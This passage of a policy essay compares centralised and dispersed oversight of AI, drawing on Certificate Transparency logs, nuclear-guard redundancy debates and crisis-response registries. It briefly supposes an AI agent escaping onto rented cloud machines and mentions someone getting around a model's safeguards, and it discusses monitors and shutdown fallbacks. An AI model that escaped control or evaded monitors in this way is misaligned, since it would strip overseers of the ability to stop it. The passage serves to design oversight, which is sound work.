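1. Before issuing a certificate, an authority normally sends a copy to several public logs.
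2. Each log returns a signed receipt, traditionally a promise to publish the certificate within 24 hours.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that comes without enough receipts. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days, from at least two different log operators.
4. Website owners, or companies working for them, search the logs for certificates that they never requested.

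The logs are Merkle trees, so anyone can check that an operator has not removed or altered an entry. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but keeping it secret is much harder. Someone who repeated the DigiNotar break-in today would have to publish the Google certificate where Google could find it, or get at least two log operators to hide it.

The logs are useful only if someone reads them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how a Croatian authority, Fina, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for an address used by one of Cloudflare's services. All twelve appeared in the logs between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare sells internet infrastructure and runs both a log and a monitoring service, yet it noticed none of them. Its system did not raise alerts for that type of certificate, and it had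 left some alerts off because there were too many to review. It also misjudged the first two reports from outsiders. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

The first generation of logs was also expensive. The certificate authority Let's Encrypt paid nearly $1 million a year in cloud costs for its own, and Aas (2025) says in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that such costs significantly limited the number of organisations willing to run one. A newer design is far cheaper. Its creator, Valsorda, reports in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* that his firm runs a log on one server for $10,000 a year. The log can be offline for nearly 22 hours in three months because certificate authorities use another log in the meantime, but Valsorda still finds the list of independent operators "uncomfortably short".

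Moving every log to the new design could have exposed them all to a common cause of failure. Partly for this reason, Chrome at first required at least one receipt from an older type of log (DeBlasio, 2025). *Discussion*, DeBlasio's post to a forum on Chrome's policy, opened a discussion on dropping that rule.

### What Google still controls

Google decides which certificate logs Chrome accepts and publishes a new list every day. Until April 2022, it also required every certificate to appear in a log Google itself ran, according to *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022).

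*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) uses automated proofs to examine whether Certificate Transparency can always identify who is responsible for a false certificate. The basic system can do so only if the log is honest, because a dishonest log could issue a receipt for a certificate and never publish it. Chrome addresses this by collecting receipts from some users who opted in and checking that the certificates appear in the logs. In the analysis, this audit removed the need to trust the logs, while a rival proposal, in which parties compare their copies of the logs, did not. However, Google runs the audit, so the stronger of these two checks depends on one company.

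Google can also stop Chrome from trusting a certificate authority. In 2025 it withdrew trust from new certificates issued by Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, citing a pattern of failures and broken promises to improve. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) shows how a central controller can limit the damage it does. The company announced the decision two months ahead, left existing certificates valid and let businesses override the decision on their own machines. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic included none of these safeguards, though officials who fear an imminent attack can't give two months' notice.

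Chrome has a fallback for a failure at Google as well. If a copy of Chrome receives no new list for 70 days, it stops enforcing the logging rule. Users lose some protection, but websites keep working.

AI developers could copy much of this system by sending hashes of their logs to several witnesses, but they would have no equivalent of the browser to make the rule hard to ignore. A compute provider could help enforce it by refusing to start a very large job without receipts from two witnesses. AI logs would also be harder to interpret than certificate logs. Google can easily recognise a false Google certificate, while an expert may need hours to work out whether an agent's action was harmful.

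### The case for central control

A central authority can act quickly, as the Commerce Department did in June. That speed would have been valuable if the threat had been as serious as officials feared. Central control also makes better use of scarce experts, since most states would struggle to staff their own laboratories for testing models.

Secrets are easier to protect when fewer organisations hold them. Responsibility is also clearer when one named official decides, because Congress knows whom to question. If five agencies share the decision, each can claim that another was in charge.

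A central body can also see patterns that no single developer can. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* gives the example of a type of jailbreak that works against models at two or more companies within a short period. It suggests monitoring what developers share, including base models, training data, cloud providers and tests. But it acknowledges that bank regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure such connections, and that nobody yet has comparable measurements for AI.

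### The case for dispersal

Dispersed control survives the loss of one office. When the federal reporting duty ended in 2025, California, New York and the EU could still create or keep their own reporting duties. Dispersed control also uses local knowledge. Hugging Face recognised an attack on its own servers before OpenAI did, and Amazon found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. A distant regulator would probably have missed both problems.

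*From Firms to Computation* (2025), a theoretical paper on AI and institutions, adds that overlapping authorities can try different rules and find out sooner which ones work. It also argues that central manipulation is harder when several parties can each block a decision.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), a paper on economic planning, instead counts veto points among the drawbacks, along with duplication, inconsistent standards and delay. Both views are right, since a veto can stop a necessary order as well as a corrupt one. Neither paper establishes how large these effects are. According to the planning paper, its model did not test dispersed decision-making.

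For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. Even with practical countermeasures, the experts put the chance of catastrophic results by 2030 above 10% for five of the risks, including the centralisation of power. These estimates are judgments about AI in general, not about oversight bodies, but an office that could switch off any leading model would itself hold a great deal of power.

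*The Digital Gorilla* draws on two constitutional ideas, federalism and the separation of powers. Under federalism, several governments can do the same job, so one can act when another does not. The separation of powers divides one job among several bodies, so none can complete a wrongful action alone. Incident reporting benefits more from federalism, and emergency shutdown benefits more from the separation of powers. The paper notes that both ideas assume a state capable of distributing power.

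### Sagan's warning about redundancy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Any additional guard might be working for the attackers. Guards may also pay less attention if they expect their colleagues to notice trouble, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

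Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how strong these effects are. Sagan's example of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective. Each additional guard then takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead reduced it by a fixed proportion, 15% or 5%. If the site is safe whenever at least one guard succeeds, and each succeeds independently, the overall effectiveness is:

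| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each time | Bunn: minus 15% each time | Bunn: minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a force of six is useless, which is hard to believe because many sites employ more than six guards. But even with the 15% reduction, a fourth guard adds little and a sixth does slightly more harm than good. No public data showed which curve was most accurate.

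Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can protect itself against traitors, because it has enough people to require two for every critical task. One traitor could be disastrous in a force of five guards but might make little difference in a force of twenty. Bunn agreed that hasty expansion carries risks, such as exhausted guards and weaker background checks, and recommended mock attacks to measure how a force's size affects its performance.

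Other researchers were divided. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a simulation that supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. In it, shared failures made additional guards counterproductive, and shirking made the problem worse. A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but not how much real guards shirk. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security and preferred to start by assessing the risks. Guards do sometimes betray the sites they protect. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

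Sagan's warning applies to AI most clearly where several people or organisations do the same job. An evaluator may examine a model less carefully if three others have the same assignment. Extra parts can also interact in unplanned ways, as when Amazon's duplicate address software, which was meant to prevent outages, caused one. Neither problem is a reason to keep only one evaluator or monitor, but adding a third or fourth needs a better justification than adding a second. Giving each one separate duties and planting faults to check who is paying attention would reduce shirking.

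### What to duplicate

Logs are the clearest thing to duplicate, because sending hashes to outside witnesses takes almost no resources. Developers should use at least three witnesses and keep a full copy of the log where their agents cannot reach it. At least two offices under different governments should also hold copies of incident reports, even though this creates more chances for a leak.

Evaluators and AI monitors are more expensive, and adding more of them helps only if they differ from one another. Each leading developer should have two outside evaluation teams that it did not choose. Each important monitor needs a second monitor that uses a different signal, even if the second one is weaker.

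### What to keep single but check

An emergency shutdown order should come from one named office and be reviewed afterwards. It should expire after three days unless a second body, with its own technical staff to examine the evidence, confirms it. This limit would make the AI Kill Switch Act much safer.

Nvidia should keep the key for routine firmware fixes, since a committee would delay urgent repairs. But it could record the hash of every firmware version in public logs, as certificate authorities do with certificates, so that customers could detect an update meant for only some of them. Any update that restricts what a chip can do should require a threshold signature from several parties.

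Cloud records are hard to duplicate because only the provider sees its customers' full usage. An inspector should therefore compare a sample of the provider's reports with its billing records, especially where the provider owns part of the customer.

### What needs an agreed fallback

Some functions will always depend on whoever controls the machines. If a developer cannot stop its model, the task falls to the data centre operator, and both should know in advance what evidence the operator needs before it acts.

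Developers also need a rule for what happens when a monitor stops reporting. Internal tests and training runs can pause, but services that hospitals rely on should continue under tighter limits while staff repair the monitor. The law should name a successor to receive a registry's files if its office closes.

### Commitments made before a crisis

Fallbacks work better if everyone knows them beforehand. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of response plans. A public authority would publish scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

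Suppose an agent has escaped onto rented machines. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to suspend the account, the provider plans to wait for an official request, and the agency plans to wait until the provider confirms that the agent is there. Each plan looks reasonable, but together they leave the agent running. A registry could reveal this problem in an afternoon. Without one, the three organisations might not discover it until the emergency.

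The proposal borrows from existing arrangements. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has standard categories for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during one. American agencies bring together the operators of critical infrastructure by sector.

Companies have reasons to resist publishing a trigger. It limits their freedom, and a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with easier access to government contracts or public computing power, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act. The bond matters because a company can rewrite a voluntary promise. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* notes that Anthropic's earlier safety policies included commitments to pause, which a 2026 revision replaced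 with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

The registry would itself be a single point of failure, and a thief who stole the plans would learn how to avoid triggering them. But if the registry closed, each organisation could still carry out its own plan, so the idea seems worth testing with a handful of scenarios. Drills would show whether the plans work. Someone independent of the people being tested should design the drills, as Bunn recommended for guards.

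### Coordination between countries

Most of the leading closed models come from American companies, but people everywhere use them and suffer if they fail. One possible template for overseeing them is banking, where the Basel Committee sets common standards and each country's supervisor applies them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes similar roles for the American, British and European AI bodies, with a shared format for reports and agreements to recognise one another's work. It argues that unanimity is unrealistic, but that the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction could discourage companies from moving to wherever the rules are weakest.

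The comparison with banking has limits. Banking standards change over years, while AI models can improve greatly within months. A central bank can lend money to contain a financial panic, but there is no comparable way to contain a dangerous model that has spread. Common standards can even create a common cause of failure if every country adopts the same flawed test.

Countries would do better to share information than to require one another's approval for a shutdown. If three governments all had to approve, any one could block it, and the delay could outlast the emergency. They could instead agree to notify one another within hours of a serious incident or a shutdown order, and to include the evidence where secrecy allows. If British officials had received Amazon's report in June, they could have tested the claim themselves and told Washington within days if it looked weak.
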